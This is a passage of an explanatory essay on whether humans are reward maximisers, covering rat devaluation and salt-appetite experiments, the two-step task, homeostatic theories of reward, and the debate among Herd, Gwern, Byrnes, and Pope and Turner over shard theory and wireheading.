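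Each of the experiment's four groups had only eight rats, and the 107% is higher than the figures for the rats that were still thirsty (53% and 66%), so the exact numbers mean little. But a further experiment with 36 rats supports the conclusion. These rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different solution, and had tried one solution while thirsty and the other while not. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had tried in that state. They had used what they learned about a particular solution to choose between actions.

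#### Rats that did not

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, describe an experiment in which rats adjusted at once. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar water and a third with nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

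The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, though from a low baseline, because they had previously avoided it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they hadn't tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

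A single cached value cannot produce this result. As with the poisoned cheese, the stored value changes only after a prediction error, and the injection causes none. Rats relying on a cached value would have backed away from the lever until they had tasted the salt in their new state, but these rats approached it before the first taste.

A planner with a fixed list of rewards would do no better. It would predict salt, find a negative reward listed for it, and back away too. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense saltiness. They therefore could not have been seeking a pleasure they remembered. To get the right answer, they had to predict the taste itself and then assess it according to their body's current needs.

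#### Why neither fixed nor flexible rewards fit both

Neither a fixed stored reward nor one that always follows the body's needs explains both results. A fixed reward explains why the rats in the experiments on thirst needed a taste before they adjusted, but it doesn't explain the salt experiment. Suppose instead that the reward depends on both the outcome and the state of the body, so that salt is worth −1 normally and 1 to an animal that needs it. That explains the salt experiment, but it wrongly predicts that the rats in the thirst experiments would also adjust at once.

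Dayan and Berridge suggest that the results differ because the salt lever was a signal, and approaching it achieved nothing, whereas the thirsty rats were working for a result. They propose that the brain may assess signals and actions differently, and that only the assessment of signals has immediate access to the body's needs. They also discuss Daw and colleagues' suggestion that a taste only makes the planner more certain of a value it already has. They regard the question as open.

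The delay before the outcome may also matter. The salt arrived right after its signal, while a rat that pressed a lever still had to go and collect its food or drink. This would fit the finding that actions close to the food stay sensitive to devaluation when lever pressing does not.

The salt experiment doesn't show that the rats were planning step by step. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes a model that stores a separate learned value for each type of reward. In such a model, the salt lever could have a stored prediction of one unit of salt and none of sugar. If the body's current weight for salt changes from −1 to 1, the lever's value changes with it, without any search through future events. This resembles the successor representation, which also keeps predictions separate from rewards. An earlier model, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), uses the state of the body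 to transform a cue's learned value. It fits the size of the change. Berridge helped to develop this model, but he and Dayan say that it doesn't explain how the brain produces the change.

The brain's response to the taste of salt also depends on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond differently to salt when an animal is short of sodium. But blocking dopamine receptors in one of the main areas these neurons reach did not reduce the appetite for salt, so the response may not drive the animal to seek it. Either way, how rewarding an outcome is depends on who receives it and the state of their body.

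### Where the reward function comes from

A reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each outcome brings. In the two-step task, the experimenters set this rule. Juechems and Summerfield ask where the rule comes from for an animal in the wild, since nothing there assigns rewards, and call this problem "the reward paradox". The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, and the brain has to work out for itself that they are good.

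One answer is that evolution set the reward function by building brains that automatically treat sweetness as good and pain as bad. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger, but doubt that it can explain everything people value. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. It is hard to see how evolution could have specified the vegetarian's valuation in advance.

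#### Reward as distance covered

They propose that value comes from progress towards desired states. The idea began with the body, which has set points for things such as water and temperature, and works to return to them. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire set points for matters such as money, health or professional status. Reward is then the amount by which an event reduces the distance between the present state and the desired one:

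reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. In the simplest version of the theory, its straight-line distance from its set point is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of water reduces this to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink. Once it has all the water it needs but is still 3 units short of food, another unit of water would take it past the set point and increase the distance from 3 to about 3.16. The same drink now has a reward of −0.16, because the value of water follows from the animal's needs and doesn't have to be assigned separately.

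This theory explains why the standard picture works so well in the laboratory. When an experimenter keeps a monkey thirsty and rewards it with juice, each drop moves the monkey about the same distance towards its set point, so that progress looks like a fixed reward. The difference would appear as the monkey's thirst was satisfied, but the experimenter usually ends the session at that point. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies a theory of this type to salt. Its reinforcement-learning model includes a drive that depends on how far the body is from its set point, which allows it to reproduce how taste and need combine.

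The evidence for set points beyond the body is weaker. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid well. They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and tended to choose whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But the experimenters paid people according to the smaller of the two animal counts, so someone who cared only about money would also have kept them balanced. The taxi study is better evidence because going home early cost the drivers money.

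Some behaviour doesn't fit the theory. Animals will keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin, which doesn't reduce their hunger. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour comes from "liking" alone, as when a person who is full has another bite of dessert, and that people may simply repeat what has worked before. They argue that researchers have neglected the pursuit of desired states, but they don't claim that it explains every choice.

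#### Giving up the goal

In a sense, this is still reward maximisation under another name. If a person starts 10 units from a goal and finishes 2 units away, the rewards along the way add up to 8, whatever the route. So as long as the goal doesn't move, getting as close to it as possible is the same as collecting as much of this reward as possible.

Pursuing a goal and pursuing a reduction in the distance to it can lead to different choices if the goal can change. Juechems and Summerfield describe a school student who decides to become a lawyer, and so studies, applies to law school and turns down invitations. Each exam she passes brings her closer to her goal, but she could eliminate the remaining distance at once by ceasing to want to be a lawyer. That would make sense if she were pursuing the reduction in distance for its own sake, but it would defeat her purpose if she wants to be a lawyer.

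People sometimes lower their ambitions and feel better for it, so the answer may vary between people and between goals. The theory doesn't yet predict when someone will do this, because it doesn't explain how goals arise. If reward is progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that people choose goals for the reward they bring. Some goals may be steps towards meeting basic needs, and others may come from friends or advertising, but Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people arrive at them.

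## The argument that people are reward maximisers

People could be maximising reward even if nobody knows where their goals come from. The usual argument for this view starts from the evidence that people plan. It has four premises:

1. People use a learned model of what leads to what to compute how much reward each action should bring.
2. Anyone who chooses the action with the highest expected reward is maximising reward.
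3. The reward in that computation is the reward signal.
4. People make the choices that matter in their lives in much the same way as they make choices in the laboratory.

If all four are true, people pursue the reward signal whenever they plan, and only ignorance and mistakes stop them from getting more of it. A person who planned well enough would then choose the signal over the things that usually produce it if they could get only one of the two.

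### Choosing by expected reward

The first premise has the best evidence. Groups of young adults who know the rules of the two-step task usually have positive planning scores, and people in the experiment by Gläscher and colleagues used transitions they had learned without any reward. But planning accounts for only part of most people's choices, and its share varies with the instructions.

Planning may not be a single process. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues suggest that goal-directed decisions lie on a continuum of "model-basedness". They also suggest that planned and cached values may belong to one system, and that habits, which store no value, may lie outside it.

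This would make the first premise easier to defend in one respect. Someone who looks up a cached value also chooses by expected reward, but with older information, so a person with a w of 0.2 would fit the argument as well as a person with a w of 0.8. But habits that don't depend on stored values would not fit it, and neither w nor the repetition score measures how much of daily life consists of them.

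In the second premise, "maximising" can mean trying to get the most reward or actually getting it. A tourist who picks the top restaurant in a ten-year-old guide is trying to get the best meal but may get a bad one. The premise is plausible only in the first sense, and even then it holds only loosely, since people often pick an option they value slightly less than another.

The premise also assumes that the number people use to choose between options is an estimate of reward, but past reward may only have helped to set that number. For example, a reader might rank novelists by how warmly her friends have praised them. The praise determines her ranking, but she is looking for a good novel rather than praise.

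### Signal or evidence

The third premise depends on a similar distinction. Butlin explains in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that a reward function has two roles in the standard theory. It defines the best behaviour as whatever brings the most reward, and it describes the feedback from which the agent learns. Learning experiments with people provide evidence about the second role. A coin changes what a participant does next, so something about the coin trains her, but that need not be her goal.

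The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates the two roles completely. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about another quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and pursues. He compares this to vision, where light on the retina changes a person's estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

On this view, a reward signal that someone produces artificially is like an optical illusion, and they can discount it once they know its source. Under the theory, people can also revise values by thinking. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without having received any new reward.

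The theory has its own difficulties. The learner will settle on the wrong values if the signal is systematically misleading, for instance if it responds to sugar when what matters is healthy eating. De Font-Reaulx also defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, so it is hard to say what would count as pursuing anything else. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he argues that rational agents don't determine an option's value, just as they don't determine its weight. People who think that things have value because someone wants them will disagree.

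But the theory doesn't have to be right to weaken the third premise. De Font-Reaulx points out that a standard learning rule still arrives at accurate values if the signal is only noisy evidence of basic value, as long as the signal is right on average. Suppose an option has a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and a coin appears. The rule raises the value to 0.75 whether the coin is a reward of 1 or evidence that the option is worth 1. In both cases, the participant makes the same next choice and the experimenter fits the same w.

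Butlin also doubts that each person has a single reward function. If the brain's learning systems use different reward functions, "the reward signal" doesn't refer to one thing, and someone could maximise one signal at the expense of another. He adds that people have to learn to value specific friendships, whereas food and some kinds of social contact are rewarding from the start. People learn to value a friend through rewarding company, but that doesn't settle whether they still value the friend only as a means to such company, as a defender of the argument could claim.

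### From coins to careers

There is little evidence for the fourth premise. Planning scores are somewhat related to life outside the laboratory, since they are slightly lower in people with compulsive symptoms, but the correlation is only about −0.12.

The story around a task also makes a large difference. In *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* (Hackel, Berg and colleagues, 2019), 65 people recruited online chose between cartoon financial advisers, each of whom had invested in one of two stocks. The task had the same structure as the spaceship task, in which two pairs of spaceships fly to two planets. The mean w was 0.83, compared with a median of 0.48 in the spaceship task. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to reason about other people, or that stocks gave them a familiar explanation for payoffs that go up and down. Participants also had to show that they had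 learned which adviser had invested in which stock before they could start. It is unclear which figure, if either, applies to a decision such as whether to marry.

People probably plan their most important decisions. Someone changes career only a few times in a lifetime, so they have little chance to learn by trial and error which career to choose. Even if people plan only when the benefit justifies the effort, as some of the experiments on arbitration suggest, that should include when they choose a career.

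In laboratory tasks, however, experimenters tell participants to win coins, so participants only have to work out how. A couple deciding whether to have a child must also work out what would make the decision a good one. People's ultimate aims should matter most in that part of the decision, and no experiment with coins tests how they do it.

### Bad estimates of reward

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine, defends the argument but accepts several facts that seem to count against it. People sacrifice their lives for others, and they usually say they would refuse the experience machine. They also seem to pursue the things that have brought them reward, such as the safety of the people they love, rather than reward itself. Herd explains these facts by arguing that people try to maximise reward but estimate it badly.

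According to Herd, a person judges a possible future by imagining the outcomes that stand out and roughly averaging how rewarding they seem. Suppose the experience machine offers 100 pleasures worth 10 each, and connecting would cause the person's family grief, which she values at −50. If she added everything up, she would get 950 and connect. But if she imagines only two of the pleasures and the grief, the average is −10, and she refuses.

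Herd therefore expects people to pursue reward more accurately as they become more rational and more capable. His example is sophisticated hedonists with plenty of time and money, who say things like "I love new experiences". They have stopped pursuing almost all the particular things people enjoy and instead pursue what those things have in common.

This account is coherent and could explain many ordinary mistakes, such as buying a holiday home because of one memorable summer. But it is strange to call the family's grief a misestimated reward, because a person in the machine would never learn of it, and so it would produce no reward signal in her. Her error would be to count it at all. If she keeps counting it after someone has explained that she will never feel it, she is hard to distinguish from a person who cares about her family.

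The two explanations make different predictions. If she has misestimated her own future reward, correcting the estimate should change her mind, but if she wants her family to be well, the correction should make no difference. In existing thought experiments about the machine, some people still refuse because of their responsibilities to others, even though they are told that they will forget having connected. Those answers favour the second explanation, although people may not fully absorb the instruction. Herd says that his case rests on theory, and he knows of no neuroscience that directly tests whether people aim at reward.

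### Gwern's argument from search

The writer Gwern claims that a model-based learner optimises reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough. His main example is a program that plays Go by searching through possible continuations of the game. When ahead, such programs give up territory that a human player would keep, because a safe win by one point counts as much as a win by fifty. The program may have learned that territory is usually good, but the search corrects this in positions where it is false.

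Suppose the program's learned evaluation gives a capture an 80% chance of winning and a quiet move 70%. A deeper search lowers the estimate for the capture to 60% and leaves the quiet move at 70%, so the program plays the quiet move. Gwern regards the learned evaluation as a cache of earlier search, and its errors affect the choice of move less as the search goes deeper. With unlimited search, the program would follow every imagined game to its end, where the rules determine the winner.

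Turner disagrees with Gwern about programs of this kind. In a 2023 note, he wrote that *Reward is not the optimization target*, the essay with the pizza example, addresses model-free methods that directly adjust how likely an agent is to take each action. Gwern concludes that the essay is irrelevant to people, who plan. Turner replies that he analysed only the model-free case but that the lesson applies more widely. He agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its success comes from searching for actions that lead to an explicit reward. But when much of its success depends on a learned evaluation, he thinks the system may be pursuing things that accompanied reward during training.

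Gwern's argument about unlimited search is convincing for Go, because the program has the rules and can check the result of any game it imagines. A person who imagines becoming a doctor can picture the wards and the tired evenings, but she can't check what reward signal she would receive in ten years. Her search ends in another learned evaluation, so more thought can make her evaluations more consistent with one another without bringing them any closer to the reward signal.

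### A planner with its own desires

This limit is central to the reply by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he accepts that people are model-based learners but denies that their plans generally aim at the reward signal. The planner he describes cannot query its reward function about hypothetical cases and can learn about it only through experience. He gives the example of someone who expected not to enjoy rewatching a film but liked it even more the second time.

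Byrnes divides the learner into a planning agent, which begins with no desires, and a simple updating process, which he pictures as "a little demon" that edits the agent's desires. He uses "desire" for anything in the agent's thinking that makes it favour one option over another, including both wanting to get out of debt and being unable to resist a cigarette.

When something happens, the editing process compares how much the agent desired it with the reward signal that arrived. If the agent had 10 points of desire for an event and the signal is −5, the process lowers the desire. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as changing the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment.

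Together, the two parts tend to increase reward, but the agent that makes the plans is pursuing its desires. When a woman arranges dinner with old friends, for example, her plan contains the friends, the restaurant and the train home. If the evening turns out better or worse than her desires led her to expect, the reward signal changes what she will want next time.

#### Why a desire for reward may stay weak

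The woman could also come to desire the reward signal itself. If she happens to be thinking about her brain chemistry when an unexpected reward arrives, the updating process may make the signal more desirable to her. Byrnes thinks this effect is limited, partly because the process may mainly credit thoughts that come slightly before the unexpected reward, which is too early for thoughts about the reward. The process may also favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas.

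He calls another obstacle "finders keepers". A child eats sweets and learns to desire them, and years later learns that sweets cause certain signals in the brain. By then the desire for sweets already predicts the reward, so little prediction error is left to create a desire for anything else. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the value of sweets reaches about 0.97 after five sweets, which leaves a prediction error of about 0.03. Even if the whole next update went to the idea of the brain signal, that idea would gain a value of less than 0.02.

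The protection is incomplete, because prediction errors return whenever rewards change. A person who often thinks about brain chemistry could then come to want the reward signal more. Byrnes allows for this by distinguishing two kinds of drive towards "wireheading", which means getting the reward signal directly instead of through the things that normally cause it. Someone with a weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while someone with a strong drive wants only reward. Byrnes thinks that, if hedonism is a fair guide, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

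Byrnes and Herd can therefore agree about how people learn and plan but disagree about why someone refuses the machine. Herd attributes the refusal to a poor estimate of reward, and Byrnes can attribute it to a desire that past reward created. Byrnes's mechanism shows that a planner's desires can differ from its reward function, but he offers it as a model of the brain and has not measured how often the two differ.

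He also accepts that most reinforcement-learning algorithms produce an agent that maximises the reward function, given unlimited time in a finite world that the agent has fully explored. The two-step task, with only six options and about 200 trials, is about as close to such a world as people get. Desires and reward should match well in the task even if they differ elsewhere, so it is a poor test of whether they differ.

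### Are the planner's preferences the real ones?

In his 2012 essay about a hidden utility function, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a different way to find maximisation in people. He suggested that people's choices are inconsistent because a planner, a model-free system and a Pavlovian system all contribute to them. The Pavlovian system makes animals approach food even in experiments where approaching the food makes it move away. Muehlhauser thought that, on reflection, he might accept an extrapolation of the planner's preferences as his own values and reject the other two systems as crude substitutes that evolution had produced to save computation. He presented this as a first impression and wrote that it was too early to know whether it would help.

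He drew on a chapter by Peter Dayan, which doesn't locate a person's preferences in the planner. Dayan supposes, for the sake of argument, that all three systems share one "Platonic" notion of utility, and shows that they could still disagree because they acquire and use information differently. If they share it, the planner has better information about how to get what they all value, but no preferences of its own. If they don't, someone who sides with the planner needs a further reason to prefer its utility to the others'.

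Removing the model-free half also creates a technical problem. Even the pure planner fitted to the two-step task learns the values of the final options by trial and error. Without those values, it could predict where each choice was likely to lead but would have no basis for preferring one choice to another.

#### Love and friendship

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, was suspicious of keeping only the system with consistent preferences, partly because it would be convenient. He imagined someone then announcing that love and friendship had been in the other two systems.

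The experiment with financial advisers provides a little evidence on this. After 150 rounds, Hackel and colleagues asked people how much they liked each adviser. People liked advisers who could be expected to pay well in future. They also tended to like advisers whose own past choices had brought them large payments, although this effect fell just short of significance across the whole group (p = 0.07). It was clear in people who relied more on cached values, and there was no sign of it in those with a w of 1.

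The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which people chose a partner for a puzzle after playing a game about sharing money. Both a partner's generosity and the size of past payments influenced their choices, although only generosity was relevant to the puzzle. Liking a cartoon adviser is very different from loving someone, but part of that liking came from a system that the hidden-utility proposal would discard. A planner that counted only its own future rewards would end a friendship as soon as the friend could offer nothing more, and many people would think less of such a friendship.

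#### Planning and endorsement

We can't infer from a person's w which values they endorse. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes may carefully plan a trip to the only shop still open, while wishing that he didn't want to smoke. A shopkeeper may give the right change out of habit and be glad that she does. If we assumed that only planned choices show what people value, we would count the smoker's unwanted craving among his values and leave honesty out of the shopkeeper's.

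In *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning*, Oguchi, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 183 students in Japan how they would divide money between themselves and another person, then compared the 46 most self-interested with the 35 who cared most about others' shares. In a task with two choices and fixed payoffs, the mean w, the weight given to model-based learning, was 0.49 in the self-interested group and 0.40 in the other. The difference was mainly in the first 40 trials, and it disappeared when the researchers used the conventional dividing line, which put everyone in one group or the other.

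The result is fragile, and the more selfish students may have been more interested in the task because the winnings went only to the participant. The result is better explained if w measures how people worked out a choice about money, since people can work out how to help others just as carefully. Treating the planner as the real self would instead imply that the more selfish students were acting on their real values slightly more than the others were.

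### When every choice counts as maximising

Some defenders of maximisation fall back on the irrefutable claim that any sequence of actions maximises some reward function. We can always write a function that gives 1 to whatever the person does at each moment and 0 to everything else. We could do the same for a man who keeps washing his hands, or for a stone rolling downhill. But we can write the function only after seeing what happened, so we can't use it to predict what someone will do.

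Requiring people to be consistent does little by itself to constrain the theory that they maximise reward. Suppose a woman picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No fixed ranking of the three fruits fits her choices. But a ranking does fit if we treat "an apple when the alternative is a banana" and "an apple when the alternative is a cherry" as different outcomes. The theory therefore has content only if it limits in advance both what can count as a reward and how finely outcomes can be divided.

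A function that predicts someone's choices may still misdescribe what they want. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticises economists' utility functions for treating preferences as black boxes. He cites a game in which children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the contents of the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two, although they understand the rule. A function fitted to these results would imply that the children prefer fewer treats, which Sotala suspects they would deny.

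Byrnes also says that the brain always chooses the more desirable of two available plans, and he intends this to be almost true by definition. On his account, someone who exercises although they "didn't want to" must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. This near-tautology does not weaken his theory, because he makes a separate and substantial claim about how reward signals change desires. However, it is not evidence that people maximise anything.

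Herd's theory also risks being unfalsifiable, because with enough errors of estimation any choice can count as a failed attempt to maximise reward. A researcher could test it by asking people, before they choose, to list the outcomes that come to mind and rate each one, and then predicting their choice from the average rating. A failed prediction would count against the theory. The researcher would also need to define reward beforehand, so that the comfort of not thinking or the good feeling of self-sacrifice could not be added once the choice was known.

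The usual analysis of the two-step task meets this standard, since the experimenters code a coin as 1 and a zero as 0 before they fit any model. Its success supports the limited claim that people who know how a task works often choose by estimating which action will bring more of the task's reward. This establishes much of the first premise, and the second as well if "maximising" means trying to get the most reward, with plenty of noise.

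The task cannot support the third premise, whatever the results. Even a participant with a w of exactly 1 could be planning for the signal, the money or the satisfaction of doing well, since the coin brings all three.

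## The argument that people are shard executors

A participant in the two-step task could plan perfectly and still want the money more than the reward signal. Shard theory is an attempt to explain how people come to want things like money. Pope and Turner set it out in 2022, drawing on general findings about brains and machine learning, but they ran no experiments to test it.

### Assumptions about the brain

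Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the large outer part of the brain, is mostly blank at birth. In their view, genes lay out its main regions, but the local connections within them are close to random until experience shapes them. On the podcast AXRP, Pope qualified this slightly, saying that the genome does specify how the cortex is structured at birth, but that this contains little information about behaviour.

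If he is right, genes can't build in a desire for anything the brain must first learn to recognise. Evolution could have wired in a simple circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but not a liking for juice pouches, because a newborn has no concept of a juice pouch and no particular group of neurons is set in advance to represent one.

They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. This learning needs no reward. They think it builds most of a person's world model, meaning what the person knows about what exists and what leads to what.

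Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, in which reward signals from hard-wired circuits strengthen thoughts as well as actions. They do not commit to a particular learning rule, which makes some of their later predictions vague.

The assumption about the cortex has attracted the most criticism. Twin studies suggest that political attitudes are partly heritable, although nobody thinks that genes contain the concept of a political party. Defenders of the theory reply that genes could affect attitudes indirectly, for example by changing how certain brain regions learn. Because this is possible, heritability figures can't easily confirm or refute the assumption.

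### The baby and the juice pouch

Suppose a baby has a circuit that produces a reward signal when she tastes sugar while hungry. She waves her arms, happens to grab a pouch of apple juice, and sips. The signal strengthens what led to the sip, such as a link between seeing a pouch in front of her and reaching for it. At this stage she has only reflexes, so she doesn't reach for a pouch that is behind her.

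A few months later she has the beginnings of a world model and can represent that there is juice behind her. One day she happens to turn round, sees the pouch, reaches for it and drinks. The reward strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes juice is behind her. Unlike her earlier links, this one depends on a belief about where the juice is, and not only on what she can see. After many such episodes she has a family of links that have led to juice, which Pope and Turner call her juice shard.

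The brain has to determine which of the events before a reward to strengthen, a problem known as credit assignment. The overview *Shard Theory* suggests that a primitive part of the brain might manage this crudely, by strengthening whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. This method would also strengthen actions that preceded the reward by coincidence. If the baby kicks her legs in one 30-second period out of five, kicking will precede about 20 of her first 100 sips, while reaching will precede all 100. She will also often kick without getting any juice. The overview therefore expects coincidental actions like kicking to survive as tics, at most, while reaching for juice becomes part of something larger.

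Once her world model is good enough, the child can consider a plan before acting on it. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as "bidding" for or against plans, meaning that each shard makes her more or less likely to adopt a plan, depending on what she expects it to bring about. Suppose she is in the living room with her father and the juice is in the kitchen. Going to the kitchen might get 3 points from the juice shard and −1 from a shard formed through her father's company, for a total of 2. Staying might get 0 and 1, for a total of 1, so she goes to the kitchen. (The theory does not specify how bids combine, so the addition is only an illustration.) If she kept changing her mind halfway, she would get neither juice nor company, so learning should gradually make her plans more consistent.

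#### Why she would refuse the wire

The child grows up, still likes juice, and learns that a surgeon could put a wire in her brain to stimulate the sugar circuit directly. Pope and Turner predict that her juice shard would bid against this plan, because her world model correctly predicts that she would drink less juice with the wire. Her childhood rewards strengthened the thoughts that had led to the sips, and those thoughts were about juice, not the circuit.

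As with the pizza, reward would also have strengthened any thoughts she had about how good the juice would feel. Pope and Turner accept that such "hedonic" shards can form and may explain why people seem to value rewarding experiences for their own sake. They think even self-declared hedonists also care about some things in the world. But their theory doesn't predict how much influence a hedonic shard will have. If someone had a shard that aimed at the reward signal itself and always outweighed the others, that person would be a reward maximiser, even though their values had developed through the same process as everyone else's.

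### A tempting argument from model-free learning

Shard theory and model-free learning sound so alike that it is easy to argue from one to the other:

1. Model-free learning strengthens whatever preceded a reward.
2. The dispositions strengthened in this way decide people's choices.
3. So people execute shards, and do not pursue reward.

If this argument worked, high repetition scores would support shard theory and high planning scores would count against it.

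Morris and Cushman's red-screen experiment is evidence that reward strengthens choices in this way. But in the standard model of the two-step task, strengthening a choice means raising an estimate of the reward it will bring. So someone could start from the same premise and conclude that people are trying to get reward.

The claim that strengthened dispositions decide people's choices is false if it refers only to model-free ones, because people also plan. It is more plausible if the dispositions include ways of planning, but then the argument is no longer about model-free learning.

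The main mistake is to treat "shard" as another word for a model-free habit. The baby's first reflex is much like a habit, but the adult's juice shard uses her world model. If the nearest shop has closed, she works out where else to buy juice, and an experimenter watching her would classify her as a planner. A habit may also not be a shard. The driver who turns left towards his old house still links the junction to a movement, but that link may no longer steer him towards anything in particular.

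On AXRP, Pope describes two ways that values can be involved in planning. He thinks that some values influence which plans come to mind. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building, for example, will probably think of firefighters, and not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Other values influence which of these plans the person prefers. Both kinds of value could operate in someone whose mixing weight is exactly 1.

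Two participants could thus have learned to care about coins in the same way, while one used cached values to get them and the other planned. Their scores would differ greatly, but shard theory could describe both equally well, so the theory is not confirmed by a high repetition score or refuted by a high planning score.

### What the theory predicts about choices

Shard theory predicts that people's choices will depend on context, because a shard has most influence in situations like those in which reward formed it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. Most of the rewards people get for helping, such as a smile, come when they are face to face with the person they help.

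This explanation is plausible, but it accounts for something people already knew, and other explanations fit just as well. For example, a rescuer at the pond can be surer that the help will work, and may worry about being judged for walking past.

Food choices may provide a better test. People who have just eaten are more likely to choose fruit over a chocolate bar for a later occasion. One explanation is that they wrongly expect to feel the same later. Pope and Turner think that many adults know they will want the chocolate, but that the shards related to craving are less active after a meal. An experimenter could ask people what they expect to want and then let them choose. If those who correctly predicted a craving still chose fruit more often when full, a mistaken prediction could not be the reason.

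#### When the reward disappears

The other main prediction is that people should keep pursuing something that used to be rewarding after it stops producing a reward signal. Suppose a woman has often pressed a lever for juice, and someone she trusts tells her about a change before she returns to the lever. The table shows how she would first respond if her choice depended on a cached value, a juice shard that can use a planner, or planning for the reward signal.

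| What she is told | Cached value | Juice shard with a planner | Planning for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lever no longer delivers juice | Presses | Does not press | Does not press |
| Juice no longer produces a reward signal | Presses | Presses | Does not press |
| A second lever produces the signal without juice | Ignores the new lever | Ignores the new lever | Presses the new lever |

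The two-step task tests only the kind of knowledge in the top row, so no repetition or planning score is evidence about the other two rows. Devaluation doesn't test them cleanly either, because falling ill after eating cheese would probably weaken a rat's cheese shard too.

#### How long the pursuit would last

The theory is also vague about how long someone would continue to pursue juice after the reward had gone. That depends on the learning rule. A cached value shrinks with each disappointment. In the simplest form of another model-free method, called policy gradient, the learner doesn't need to store values at all. It directly adjusts its tendency to take the action it has just taken:

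change in tendency = learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the action)

Tendencies to take the other actions move the opposite way. Suppose two actions are equally likely, the learning rate is 0.5, and the learner takes one and receives a reward of 1. The tendency to take the rewarded action rises by 0.25 and the other tendency falls by 0.25, so the probability of the rewarded action rises from 50% to about 62%. If the reward then stops permanently, every later update is multiplied by zero, and the probability stays at about 62% however many times the learner goes unrewarded.

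*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes such an agent, which might behave exactly as before even after its designers set every reward to zero. But many versions of the method subtract the average past reward before each update. A reward of zero then counts as negative, and the tendency fades. Since Pope and Turner leave open which rule the brain uses, their theory fits both a woman who loses interest in juice within a week and one who drinks it for the rest of her life.

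### Turner's revisions

Turner has changed his argument about reward several times since 2022. He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he revised this, because reward can do more than strengthen existing thoughts. The revision weakens the explanation of why the juice drinker refuses the wire, because if reward can also create new lines of thought, never having thought about her sugar circuit does not fully protect her.

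Turner's 2023 note limited his essay to model-free training. In 2025 he added a comment about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. He wrote that he had not realised in 2022 that such a program could already have thoughts about reward when it received its first reward. The reward might then strengthen those thoughts.

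People may differ from one another, and from their younger selves, in the same way. A baby tastes juice years before she has any idea of reward, like the child in Byrnes's example of sweets. But someone who takes up sailing at 40 already knows that hobbies can be enjoyable, and may think about the enjoyment from the first day. Shard theory's explanation of why people want things other than reward is therefore more convincing for tastes they acquire early in life.

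Supporters can reply that by the age of 40 a person has many other shards, which influence what she takes up. *Shard Theory* points out that most people avoid heroin although they know how strongly it activates their reward circuits, and calls this inexplicable if people are trying to get reward. That goes too far, because someone trying to maximise lifetime reward might avoid heroin for fear of years of misery afterwards.

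The overview's other example is better. A student turns down the best law school that has accepted her because she thinks it would make her more selfish, and she doesn't want that. If she refuses even though she expects that she would be happy and successful as a more selfish lawyer, she isn't choosing the future with the most reward. But the example is hypothetical, and a real student's reasons would be harder to separate.

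### Planners that come from model-free training

Gwern objects that restricting the claim to model-free training doesn't protect Turner's conclusion, because a model-free method can produce a learner that is itself model-based. He imagines two programs, trained by the same model-free method, that choose between a left arm and a right arm. Only the left arm gives a high reward. One program receives no information when it chooses, and learns to go left. If the designers stop the training and swap the arms, it keeps going left forever.

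The other program has a memory and receives a record of its recent rewards. The designers swap the arms many times during its training. When they swap the arms again after training has ended, the program tries the left arm perhaps five times without success, then changes to the right. It can do this without any change to its internal connections because it learned during training how to learn from recent rewards.

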